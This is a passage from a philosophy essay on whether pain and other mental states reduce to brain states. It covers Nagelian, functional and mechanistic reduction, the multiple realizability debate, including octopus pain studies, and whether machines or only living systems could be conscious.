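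P(T | E) / P(D | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | D)] × [P(T) / P(D)].

If both theories make E equally likely, the fraction in the square brackets on the left is 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

The evidence is still relevant, because dualism by itself allows many degrees of dependence, including a soul that reasons perfectly well without a brain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dependence as thorough as the evidence indicates has a one in four chance under dualism without specified laws, and is certain under physicalism. Even odds then become four to one in favour of physicalism. Adding complete dependence to dualism afterwards doesn't change these odds, because the more specific theory was only a quarter as probable to begin with. A dualist can dispute the one in four, and there is no agreed way to set it.

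The remaining argument is that physicalism is simpler. J. J. C. Smart made it in 1959, when he defended the identity of sensations with brain processes. If an ache is a brain process, no law is needed to connect them, just as no law connects water with H₂O. The dualist needs an extra fundamental law for every basic kind of feeling. Smart also thought these laws would be peculiar, because he expected physicists to discover new ultimate laws about simple things such as particles, not about arrangements of billions of neurons.

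Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, turns Smart's suspicion into a dilemma about what F could be. The dualist wants the law to explain why human feelings go with human brain states, so F must actually accompany those feelings, but it must also be basic enough for a fundamental law. A pattern of neural firing is not basic enough. Physicists would not accept a law that mentioned the visual cortex, just as most of them do not now accept that "measurement" belongs in the fundamental laws of quantum mechanics. One could instead list every arrangement of particles that amounts to the pattern, but the list would be enormous and its members would have nothing simple in common.

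Dualists can try to avoid the objection by supposing that particles have faint proto-feelings, or that information is a fundamental feature of the world and F is a property of information. Schaffer calls such views "wild". He argues that each adds a controversial claim about physics or the mind and so makes the whole less plausible, though he doesn't claim that they are false. A dualist might also ask why fundamental laws of a new kind should resemble the old ones. Smart's intuition carries less weight here than Schaffer's argument, which relies on how physicists treat laws in general.

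Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory over another only if both account for the facts. If identifying an ache with a brain process leaves out how the ache feels, then physicalism has fewer laws only because it explains less. Most property dualists accept that physicalism is simpler but hold that it leaves out how experiences feel.

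## What it takes to reduce one thing to another

Anyone who thinks that a toothache is a brain process needs an account of how people find out that one thing is another. Philosophers of science developed their accounts of reduction mainly from physics, where they could agree that some reductions had succeeded. Their most common example is temperature, which physicists explain by the motion of molecules. Four accounts of how such explanations work have mattered for the philosophy of mind, and each partly fits pain.

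### The temperature of a gas

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), treated a reduction as an explanation of one theory's laws by a theory from another field. He set two formal conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* calls connectability and derivability. Connectability matters when the older theory has a term that the newer one lacks, such as "temperature". An extra assumption, called a bridge law, must then link the term to something in the newer theory. Derivability requires the older laws to follow logically from the newer theory and the bridge laws.

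Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V contains N gas molecules, each of mass m. To keep things simple, assume that the molecules have no size, do not attract one another and bounce off the walls without losing speed. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It has to travel 2L before it hits the same wall again, which takes 2L/vₓ seconds. Its average push on the wall is therefore mvₓ²/L. Adding up the pushes of all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

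P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V,

where the angle brackets mean an average. The molecules move equally in all three directions, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. If we write ⟨E⟩ for the mean kinetic energy, ½m⟨v²⟩, we get

PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

Temperature does not appear in this equation. The law to be explained is PV = NkT, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. To get from one to the other, a physicist needs the bridge law

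⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

Substituting (3/2)kT for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule gives PV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the mean energy is 1.5 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A mole of gas has 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so their energies add up to about 3,740 joules. If the mole fills 24.6 litres (0.0246 cubic metres), the pressure should be two thirds of 3,740 divided by 0.0246, or about 101,000 pascals. This is ordinary atmospheric pressure, and a gauge would show the same value.

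The bridge law has consequences that experimenters can test separately, which helps answer the worry that it is a fudge, found just by comparing the two equations. If it is true, warming a gas of single atoms by one kelvin at constant volume should take (3/2)k of energy per atom, or about 12.5 joules per mole. Measurements on helium and argon match this prediction.

### Nagel's account applied to pain

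To reduce pain in Nagel's way, scientists would need a bridge law linking it to some kind of brain activity, which we can call B. The table compares the two cases.

| | Temperature of a gas | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Laws to explain | PV = NkT | Injuries usually hurt; people try to stop what hurts; opioids relieve pain |
| Newer theory | Mechanics, applied to molecules | Physiology, applied to neurons |
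| Derivation within the newer theory | Complete, for an idealised gas | Partial: how signals get from an injury to the brain, and from the brain to the muscles |
| Bridge law | ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT | "Someone is in pain if and only if B occurs", but nobody knows exactly what B is |
| Separate tests | Heat capacities of helium and argon | A few, such as that the brain pattern for painful heat weakens under an opioid |

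Most of the gaps in the right-hand column are gaps in current knowledge, which neuroscientists might fill. Many philosophers think that creatures with very different brains could also feel pain, in which case there may be no single B to find. *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (Kim, 2005) argues that even if neuroscientists filled every gap, a reduction of this kind would be philosophically empty, because dualists can accept it. Leibniz, for example, thought that minds and bodies never affect each other and that God coordinated them from the beginning. If he was right, there could be an exact law linking pain with B even though pain is not physical. Other dualist theories entail that such laws exist.

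Herbert Feigl argued in 1958 that a law linking brain events to experiences would be odd, because anybody can check a brain event but only one person can inspect the experience. No physical theory, however complete, would entail such laws, so he called them "nomological danglers", meaning that they would hang off the rest of science. The bridge law for temperature differs in that anybody with the right instruments can measure both sides of it.

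It isn't obvious that Kim has found a fault in Nagel's account. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) argue that the account's supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that do not refute it. Its compatibility with dualism seems to be a difficulty of the second kind. Nagel described how one theory can explain the laws of another, and the calculation for the gas would work just as well if temperature merely accompanied the motion of the molecules. So physicists need some justification beyond the derivation for saying that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

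### Churchland's approximate image

Another problem for Nagel is that many of the laws scientists have reduced are false, and true premises can't entail a false conclusion. According to PV = NkT, a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin should have a pressure of about 25 atmospheres. Its real pressure is about a tenth lower because its molecules attract one another. Here one can blame the simplifying assumptions used to derive the law. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Paul Churchland argues that this won't always work, because some older theories were wrong about what exists. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Modern physics can reproduce a fair amount of what their theory got right, but there is no caloric for a bridge law to link to anything.

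Churchland concludes that physicists never deduce the older theory at all. They deduce an image of it:

newer theory + limiting assumptions → a set of laws with roughly the same structure as the older theory.

The image of the older law is written in the newer theory's own vocabulary. For the gas it is PV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, which has the same form as PV = NkT. The deduction does not use the bridge law, which becomes a pair of expressions, (2/3)⟨E⟩ and kT. Replacing the first with the second turns the image into the gas law.

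For Churchland, whether the paired expressions refer to the same thing depends on how smooth the reduction is. If the limiting assumptions are nearly true and most of the old laws have close counterparts, we can reasonably say that the old property is the new one, as we do with temperature. When the fit is poor, as with caloric, we say that the old thing never existed.

This gives Churchland an answer to the objection that nobody can deduce from the physics of molecules that a fire is warm. He agrees that nobody can, but says this is only because that physics doesn't contain the word "warm". Apart from trivial cases, no theory entails sentences containing a word it lacks. If this prevented reduction, temperature couldn't be reduced either.

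If everyday psychology has any laws, one is that people mind being in pain, but patients with pain asymbolia don't. Churchland's account can accommodate this exception because a neuroscience of pain need only yield something close to the law, perhaps with one state for the sensation, another for the unpleasantness, and an explanation of why they usually occur together. If the two occurred separately often enough, scientists might stop talking about "pain" and use two words instead. Churchland thinks much of everyday psychology may be abandoned, as caloric was, because it explains and predicts rather little. He also thinks people could learn to recognise their own brain states by introspection, much as wine tasters learn to pick out tannin, and he uses this idea to argue against the claim that physical facts leave out what experience is like.

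The step from smoothness to identity is weak. Smoothness depends on how well two sets of laws match, and laws describe what states cause and what causes them. If Leibniz's God had made separate minds and bodies run in parallel, the laws of the mind could match the laws of the brain in every detail, and the reduction would be perfectly smooth. Churchland would reply that identity is the best explanation of such a match. This is a good reply, but it is close to Smart's argument from simplicity and open to the same objection. Kim finds no good reason to believe that feelings are identical with neural states, and he thinks the appeal to what such identities would explain fails.

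### Kim's functional reduction

In Kim's method, one defines the thing to be reduced by its causal role and then looks for whatever fills, or realizes, that role. *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* illustrates the method with genes. A gene is, by definition, whatever encodes and transmits genetic information. Biologists found that stretches of DNA do this, so genes are stretches of DNA, at least in the organisms they studied. Similarly, we could define temperature as the property that evens out between two bodies left in contact and that makes the mercury in a thermometer rise. In a gas, mean kinetic energy does these things.

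Kim's own example is pain. In Ana's case the reduction would go like this:

1. Activity B is occurring in Ana's brain.
2. In humans, tissue damage causes B, and B causes wincing and groaning.
3. To be in pain is to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes wincing and groaning.
4. Therefore Ana is in pain.

The first two lines are empirical findings and the third is a definition. Kim holds that definitions don't count as premises, so the argument derives a fact about pain from physical and behavioural facts alone. It uses no bridge law that a dualist could treat as an extra law of nature. The argument also explains why pain occurs with B instead of some other activity, because B fills the role. If something else fills the role in dogs, scientists can reduce dog pain separately. Kim even allows that the basis of Ana's pain might differ between Tuesday and Thursday.

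Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, object that such local reductions don't add up to the reduction of a theory. If psychological laws about pain hold for both people and dogs, Kim's method explains each kind of pain separately but not why the same laws cover both. Kim accepts something like this consequence, since he thinks that if pain has many different bases, pain in general lacks the causal unity that scientists expect of a natural kind.

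The third line matters more, and Kim himself rejects it. He accepts definitions of this kind for believing and wanting but not for feelings, because feelings could apparently be inverted. It seems that two people could sort, name and react to colours in the same way even though one sees ripe tomatoes the way the other sees grass. If so, what a feeling does not determine what it is like. Kim prefers this case to zombies because it assumes less. He considers these reasons weighty, though he allows that the question may still be open, and concludes that if functional reduction fails for feelings, no other kind of reduction will succeed.

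Inversion is harder to imagine for pain than for colour. We can easily imagine red and green changing places, but we can barely make sense of a state that felt like a warm bath and still made Ana clutch her jaw and beg for it to stop. A functionalist can argue that at least the unpleasantness of pain is closely connected to what pain makes people do. The sensation, which asymbolia leaves intact, is a better candidate for inversion.

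Kim's opponents and allies can agree on why temperature is easier to reduce than pain. A definition of temperature can leave out how warmth feels, because that feeling is an effect hot things have on us, and psychologists can explain it separately. We cannot set aside how pain feels, because that is what we wanted to explain.

### Mechanisms and their parts

Biologists seldom derive one set of laws from another. They explain how a heart pumps by describing its muscle and valves, what each does and how they are arranged. This is a mechanistic explanation, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as one that shows how a system's parts, through their activities and organisation, together produce what the system does. Gas pressure has a simple mechanistic explanation, in which the parts are molecules and their activity is hitting the container's walls.

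Physiologists can describe much of the mechanism of toothache. When the pulp of a tooth is inflamed, chemicals open channels in its nerve endings, and electrical pulses travel along the nerve to the brainstem. Other neurons carry the signal to the thalamus and on to the cortex, including the insula. A chemical has to carry the signal across the gap between one neuron and the next, and these crossings often succeed only 10–20% of the time, so many neurons have to fire together for the signal to spread. A dentist's injection works by blocking the channels that the pulses need.

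Philosophers disagree about whether mechanistic explanation is reductive. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that it is, because such explanations depend on identifying kinds of parts that recur from case to case. They are therefore committed to identities between types, which for the mind would mean reducing mental states to brain states. *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* argues instead that mechanisms support a form of antireductionism, because the behaviour of a whole is more than the sum of its parts.

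The second argument depends on what "more" means. A single molecule has no pressure, and a single neuron can't make anyone clutch their jaw. So a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, though the parts and their organisation may explain those properties completely. Churchland warns about the same ambiguity in the word "emergent". Scientists often apply it to any property that appears when parts are suitably organised, and he thinks feelings are probably emergent in this sense. Philosophers more often mean a property that does not consist in any such organisation, and only this kind of emergence conflicts with reduction.

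### Falkenburg's argument that neurons are not parts of an experience

The philosopher of physics Brigitte Falkenburg thinks that mechanistic explanations cannot reach consciousness. In a chapter of Vogelsang, Hattenbach and colleagues' *Was die Welt im Innersten zusammenhält* (2017), a German collection about the concept of matter, she traces the method back to Galileo and Newton. A scientist first takes a phenomenon apart to find its components and causes, then shows that the components together produce it. Newton split white light into colours with a prism and then overlapped two spectra to get white light again. Falkenburg's argument about consciousness has three steps:

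1. A mechanistic explanation explains a whole by the causal activities of its parts.
2. Neither the brain nor the neurons in it are related to conscious experience as parts to a whole, or as a whole to its parts.
3. So there is no mechanistic explanation of conscious experience.

Scientists can still match experiences with neural activity, and she considers this a useful guide to research but not an explanation. She thinks the word "information", which people apply both to brains and to what they understand, only hides the gap. In *Mythos Determinismus* (2024), she argues that the contents of consciousness are not components of the brain that anyone could measure, which limits any reduction that works by taking things apart. The book opens with a similar point from Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts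 pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception.

Falkenburg's second step assumes that Ana's ache is not a neural event, which an identity theorist denies. If the ache is a neural event, the firings of particular neurons are parts of it, whether or not Ana can tell. The step seems plausible at first because the ache seems to have a location, a rhythm and an intensity, and doesn't seem to contain any neurons. But people can fail to notice the parts of something they take part in or see from afar. A soldier may not notice most of the thousands of small actions that make up a battle, and a distant cloud doesn't look as though it consists of droplets.

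A mechanist can also accept the second step and reject the first as it stands. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* discusses a criterion, associated with Carl Craver, on which something is a component of a mechanism if it is one of the things or activities organised such that a system S does ψ. If S is a car and ψ is accelerating, the pistons are components. They are parts of the car, and it would be strange to ask whether they are also parts of the acceleration. Similarly, molecules are parts of a gas, not of its pressure. For toothache, S is Ana and ψ is her capacity to feel pain. Neurons are parts of Ana, so the explanation has the part–whole relation it needs.

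This reply is right about the form of mechanistic explanations. If Falkenburg's requirement excluded experience because neurons aren't parts of it, it would also exclude acceleration and pressure, which are model cases. But she could restate her objection without mentioning parts of experiences, because the part–whole relation is not the real obstacle. In the model cases, we can work out what the whole must do from what its parts do. The pressure of a gas, for example, follows from the masses, speeds and number of its molecules. The quantities of the whole are often just totals, like the 3,740 joules in a mole of gas. Physiologists may one day work out in the same way how Ana detects the damage, pulls away from the cold drink and rings the dentist, but nobody has shown how to work out that it hurts. If we describe her capacity as "detecting damage and reacting to it", the mechanism explains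 it. If we describe it as "feeling pain", we also need the claim that feeling pain consists in such detecting and reacting, which is the third line of Kim's derivation.

### Meixner's dilemma

Uwe Meixner, a dualist, thinks that reducing mental events to physical ones is pointless even if physicalism is true. In *The Reductio of Reductive and Non-reductive Materialism* (2008), he takes reducing one event to another to mean identifying them. If a mental event is already identical to a physical event, there is no need to identify them, and if it isn't, identifying them is a mistake. He concludes that reductive materialism is either superfluous or false.

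The second half of the dilemma is sound if reducing one thing to another means identifying the two. It applies to a materialist who has begun to doubt that every mental event is a physical event and so claims only that every mental event is reducible to one. Meixner shows that this weaker-sounding claim doesn't help, because it entails the claim the materialist doubts.

The first half confuses a fact with the discovery of the fact. The morning star was the evening star long before any astronomer worked this out, and it was still worth working out. By Meixner's reasoning, it would have been superfluous to reduce the temperature of a gas to the energy of its molecules, because the one was always the other. But hardly anybody knew this before the nineteenth century, and physicists learned it through derivations and measurements like those above. The reduction gave people a reason to believe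 the identity, as we would expect from Churchland's account, and it explained why gases obey the gas law.

A reduction of pain could be a discovery in the same way, if the identity holds. Meixner thinks it doesn't, for a reason independent of the dilemma. He argues that readers can make their present visual experience go away by closing their eyes, and that nothing outside the body goes away with it. Nothing inside the body, he says, is an array of shapes and colours seen from a point of view, so he concludes that the experience is nowhere in the physical world. However, closing one's eyes also stops a good deal of activity in the visual cortex. And an experience of something red and round need not itself be red and round, just as a description of a long journey need not be long. A physicalist who gives this answer still has to explain how activity that has no colour can make anything look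 coloured.

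## Whether the same mental state can occur in different physical structures

Suppose neuroscientists find B, the brain activity that goes with pain in people. If pain is B, nothing can be in pain without B. But a dog with a cracked tooth seems to be in pain, and so does an injured octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike a human's. If either animal is in pain without B, then pain isn't B. Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realizability. From the 1970s it persuaded most of them to give up the identity theory, and it is still a standard reason for holding that mental states are irreducible even though everything is physical.

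### Putnam's argument about pain

Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States*, which appeared in 1967, contains the original argument. In outline it goes like this:

1. Creatures with very different nervous systems can be in pain.
2. If pain is a physical type, then every creature in pain must be in a state of that type, and no other creature can be.
3. No physical type meets this condition.
4. So pain is not a physical type.

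The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Line 2 only spells out what identity involves. Putnam pointed out that if pain is identical to a physical state, then the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in it. Any creatures on other planets that feel pain must also be capable of that state.

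Putnam did not claim to have proved line 3. He thought it very probable, but he also mentioned that octopuses and mammals have almost identical eyes, which evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. Perhaps evolution has arrived at a single physical basis for pain in the same way. But identity theorists held that every mental state is a brain state, so they would need the same luck with hunger, thirst and everything else. One state that mammals and octopuses share, with a different physical basis in each, would refute them. (It would refute only the general claim. If the state was hunger, pain might still be a brain state.)

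Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He described a creature by a table that gives, for each internal state and sensory input, the probability of every next state and movement. To be capable of pain, a creature would need sense organs that normally detect damage and would have to rank their signals among the things it least wants. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, and Putnam observed that even a body with a soul could fit such a table.

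### Fodor's argument about the sciences

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the point about pain to how sciences in general classify things. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that when good and bad money circulate at the same face value, people hoard the good money. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve dollar bills, strings of wampum or signed cheques. Each exchange has a physical description, but these descriptions have nothing interesting in common. A physicist could cover them all only with a huge list of physical descriptions joined by "or", and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that list appeared in a law of physics.

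Fodor thought that psychology was probably like economics in this respect. If so, no laws link types of mental state with types of neural state, and psychology cannot be reduced in Nagel's way, which requires such bridge laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from Zenon Pylyshyn that fits intentional acts better than the example of pain does. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Almost anyone can predict the next digit, because the pedestrian wants help and knows the emergency number. A physiologist who looked only at neurons and finger muscles could explain this one case but would miss the generalisation that covers all such cases, because people learn the number in countless ways and can dial it with countless movements.

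Every pain and wish could still be a physical event. Each exchange of money is a physical event, such as paper passing from one hand to another, even though "exchange of money" is not a physical type. Fodor used the term "token physicalism" for the general claim that every event the sciences cover is a physical event. So Ana's ache on Tuesday can be an event in her brain, and an octopus's pain can be an event in its nervous system. The argument from multiple realizability doesn't establish token physicalism, but physicalists can accept the argument by adopting token physicalism.

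### Whether octopuses feel pain

Putnam cited no evidence when he wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", but there is now some. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected dilute acid into one arm of each of several octopuses, then kept each animal for a while in the chamber of its tank it had preferred. Afterwards these octopuses avoided that chamber, while animals injected with salt water did not. Octopuses injected with acid also came to prefer a chamber where they had been given a local anaesthetic, but the anaesthetic did not change the preferences of uninjured animals. The acid-injected octopuses also tended the wound, and some stripped the skin from it with their beaks.

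A reflex would explain an octopus pulling its arm away, but not its later choice of where to spend its time. The results suggest that the octopuses found the injection unpleasant and remembered this. Yet their nervous systems are organised very differently from ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and no cerebral cortex. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

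This is fairly good evidence that creatures without our kind of brain can be in pain. For the argument to work, though, the octopus and Ana must be in the same type of state, which is a slightly stronger claim. An identity theorist can say that the octopus has a state of its own, with some of the causes and effects of human pain, and that we call both "pain" for convenience. Behaviour alone can't refute this, because states that feel different might lead to the same choice of chamber.

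### Brains that reorganise

The same mental state could occur in different physical structures within a single species if a person's brain can be reorganised without changing their mental states. People who have been blind from an early age read Braille using the back of the cortex, which sighted people use for vision. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues sent magnetic pulses into this area. The pulses caused blind readers to make mistakes and sometimes feel missing or extra dots, but did not impair sighted people's ability to recognise letters by touch. In 2008 Maurice Ptito and colleagues stimulated the area in blind people and in blindfolded sighted people. The sighted participants reported flashes of light, but some of the blind participants felt touches on their fingers.

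Surgeons have redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of very young ferrets so that the signals reached the auditory cortex. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues taught ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. When a light was then shown where only the rewired hemisphere would respond to it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. So the auditory cortex can support something like sight, though the ferrets saw less sharply with the rewired hemisphere than ferrets normally do.

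These experiments are better evidence that one structure can support different mental states than they are for Putnam's claim that one mental state can occur in different structures. The touch sensations that Ptito's blind participants felt come closest to supporting Putnam's claim, because surgeons can produce similar sensations in sighted people by stimulating the areas for touch. However, a pulse to the back of the brain may excite those areas through connections between the two regions, in which case the sensation could have the same neural basis in everybody.

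### Kim's dilemma

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Kim is willing to grant that pain has many physical bases, but argues that this hurts the anti-reductionist more than the reductionist. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist finds that a million pieces of jade are all green, then learns that every piece was jadeite. The sample provides no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore really two laws, one for each mineral, and jade is not a scientific kind, because what we learn about some samples doesn't carry over to the rest.

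Now suppose that pain has one physical basis in humans, Nₕ, another in reptiles, Nᵣ, and another in octopuses, Nₒ, and that there are no others. By the laws of nature, then,

a creature is in pain if and only if it is in Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₒ.

Putnam had considered a list of all the physical states that can realize pain and refused to take it seriously, and Fodor thought it too miscellaneous to appear in laws. Kim asks why pain should be any more fit for laws, since it occurs in exactly the same cases. If the list is fit for laws, he argues, scientists can reduce pain to it. If it isn't, then pain isn't either, so there can be no general science of pain, and scientists will have to study and reduce human pain and octopus pain separately. A psychologist who finds that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious would have no reason to expect the same of octopuses.

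David Lewis had already defended separate reductions in 1969 by comparing them to lottery results. "The winning number is 3" and "the winning number is 61" seem contradictory until somebody adds "this week" to one and "last week" to the other. Similarly, pain could be one thing in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature seems to work the same way. The Stanford entry notes that even a vacuum, which has no molecules whose energy could be averaged, can have a temperature, and nobody concludes from this that the temperature of a gas is irreducible.

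Ned Block, an anti-reductionist, objects that separate reductions don't explain what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that this gives us a concept of pain even though no single property matches it. He adds that anyone who thinks all pains also share the fact that they hurt would reject reduction even if every creature had the same kind of brain. This is probably right, but it means that his dilemma is aimed at functionalists and poses little problem for someone who thinks that Ana's ache and the octopus's feel similar.

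Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) also disputes the comparison with jade. The laws of nature restrict what can think or feel, which is why a teacup cannot think. The physical bases of a mental state are therefore probably less varied than the list suggests. Natural selection produces further similarities, since animals facing similar problems tend to evolve similar solutions. If sharp pains make people anxious because this helped our ancestors survive, there is some reason to expect the same in other evolved creatures. Block expects these similarities to be greater in how creatures are designed than in what they are made of, so psychology would still have its own kinds.

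His answer saves general psychology if the similarities are deep enough, and nobody knows whether they are. It also gives up some of the independence that Fodor wanted. Barry Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "irreducible." It could mean that psychologists need concepts and methods that physicists lack, or that there are psychological laws over and above those of physics. Loewer accepts the first claim but finds the second implausible, because if the laws of physics determine what every particle does, they also determine which regularities hold among the things particles make up. Fodor, who wanted separate laws, admitted that he had no idea why there should be anything except physics.

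### Comparing brains and minds at the same grain

Two physical structures can differ and still share a physical type. The molecules in a flask of gas keep changing arrangement even when the temperature stays constant, but physicists can still reduce temperature because all the arrangements have the same mean energy. To support line 3 of Putnam's argument, the brains of two creatures must therefore differ at every level of description that a neuroscientist might use.

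William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) similarly argues that philosophers who find multiple realization everywhere tend to classify mental states broadly and brain states narrowly. An octopus and a person both count as hungry if they look for food, but their brains count as different if the cells are arranged differently. Described broadly, both brains might have a system that detects low energy reserves and drives the search for food. Described narrowly, their hunger differs too, since the person's may include a wish for toast. The mental and physical types might therefore match if both are described at the same level of detail.

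Bechtel and Mundale point out that neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about human vision from monkeys. They argue that this research would hardly have succeeded if the same visual function had a different basis in each species. John Bickle describes a more surprising similarity at the molecular level. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of reactions inside their cells to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. By altering one protein in the chain, experimenters have bred animals that can form short-term memories but not lasting ones.

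Anti-reductionists have answered both points. Humans and monkeys inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so these areas should be expected to work alike. *Testing Multiple Realizability* argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved separately, which is why octopuses matter more to the dispute than monkeys. On memory, Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins in Bickle's chain vary between species. It is also doubtful that the chain could be identical with remembering, since similar reactions occur in cells outside the brain that remember nothing. The chain is necessary for lasting memories, but to be identical with them it would also have to be sufficient.

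Carrie Figdor uses neuroscience to defend multiple realization. Brain scans of people doing the same task often show activity in different areas, and sometimes the areas differ when one person repeats the task. Neuroscientists use the term "degeneracy" when different structures can do the same job, so they can't all be assuming that each function has one basis. The advice to describe minds and brains at the same grain, or level of detail, is also hard to follow. According to a post on the Brains blog, *What is "the grain problem"?*, vision, colour vision and three-colour vision are clearly narrower and narrower mental types, but it is unclear what the equivalent series of brain states would be. Without a common scale, a reductionist can choose whichever neural description matches the mental type.

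### A stricter test

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro tried to say exactly what would count as a real case, first in a 2012 article and then in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Polger's encyclopedia article *Multiple Realizability* (2024) puts the main idea into the definition, which requires physical realizers that are "relevantly different". A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not relevantly different, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. According to the Stanford entry, two systems have to meet these conditions:

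- psychologists, or whoever studies the function, classify the two systems together;
- the science that studies their physical make-up classifies them separately;
- the physical differences are among the features by which each system performs the shared function;
- the physical variation is greater than the variation in the function itself.

Polger and Shapiro require that the systems be "differently the same". Single-lens eyes and the compound eyes of insects meet this requirement, since both enable an animal to see, but by different optical means. The rewired ferrets don't meet it, because the difference in their brains comes with a difference in how well they see. Monkeys with a damaged nerve in the hand are another supposed case. The part of the cortex that used to respond to that nerve begins to respond to a different part of the hand, but this changes its function, so the monkey does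 not have one function with two physical bases. Polger and Shapiro conclude that true cases are much rarer than philosophers had assumed, and that an identity theory can survive a few.

The condition on variation may be too strict. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that living things often keep a function steady while its underlying parts change, and that the test would probably exclude many such cases. Aizawa argues that some of them pass even if the function must stay exactly the same, because one change can compensate for another. For example, a copper wire twice as long as another, with twice the cross-section, has exactly the same resistance. Similarly, in 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small nerve circuit that drives part of a crustacean's stomach, and found that cells and connections of very different strengths could produce almost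 identical rhythms. These circuits seem to differ greatly in their physical properties but hardly at all in function. However, a stomach rhythm is not a mental state, and a reductionist could propose the basic layout common to all the simulated circuits as the shared type.

Umut Baysan raises a different objection, that Polger and Shapiro discuss only actual cases. Line 1 of Putnam's argument is that different creatures *can* be in pain, so a merely possible creature would be enough to support it. Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about what is possible need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be plenty of actual cases. This is reasonable if the question is which creatures the laws of nature allow. It is less convincing if the claim is that the identity is necessary, because a single coherent possibility of a creature in pain without B would refute that claim, however unlikely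 the creature was to exist.

### Living tissue or organisation

The argument from possible creatures has usually relied on machines. Putnam and Fodor both assumed that an automaton could share our psychology. Many scientists still accept a version of this view, computational functionalism, on which carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever physical system does it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his view, an octopus could be conscious because it is made of living cells, as we are, but a computer running an exact simulation of Ana's brain might feel nothing.

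One of Seth's reasons is that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. The same program can run on different computers because engineers design them to make the physical details irrelevant. In a brain, activity continually alters the tissue, and neurons respond to diffusing gases and blood chemistry as well as to electrical pulses, so it is unclear which of these details one could replace without loss. Seth's other main reason is that, on his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body in order to keep it alive, and feelings such as hunger and fear are closely connected to these predictions. This regulation extends down to individual cells, which, unlike the parts of a computer, have to keep repairing and rebuilding themselves.

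The best-known argument on the other side is one David Chalmers made in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, Ana's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. Her behaviour stays the same, so she goes on complaining about her tooth. If the finished machine feels nothing, then either her ache vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or it faded while she sincerely insisted that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would still be in pain. Seth doubts that such chips are possible, because a device that did everything a neuron does, including its chemistry and self-repair, might have to be alive. A functionalist can reply that the chip has to reproduce only what affects the signals other neurons send, and that brains must tolerate some imprecision because their cells are noisy. How much of a neuron's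 chemistry the chip could then leave out is an open empirical question.

Both sides also appeal to simulation. John Searle, from whom Seth takes the phrase "biological naturalism", observed that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a calculation, so the storm comparison helps his case only if we already know that consciousness is more like wetness than like arithmetic.

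Present evidence can't easily separate the two views, because every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is both alive and organised in a complicated way. Patients under deep anaesthesia are alive and apparently feel nothing, so life isn't sufficient for consciousness, but Seth claims only that it is necessary. Block wrote in a 2025 article, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, that a machine may be a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the computations matter, but that the animal may be the better candidate if the biological processes that carry them out matter.

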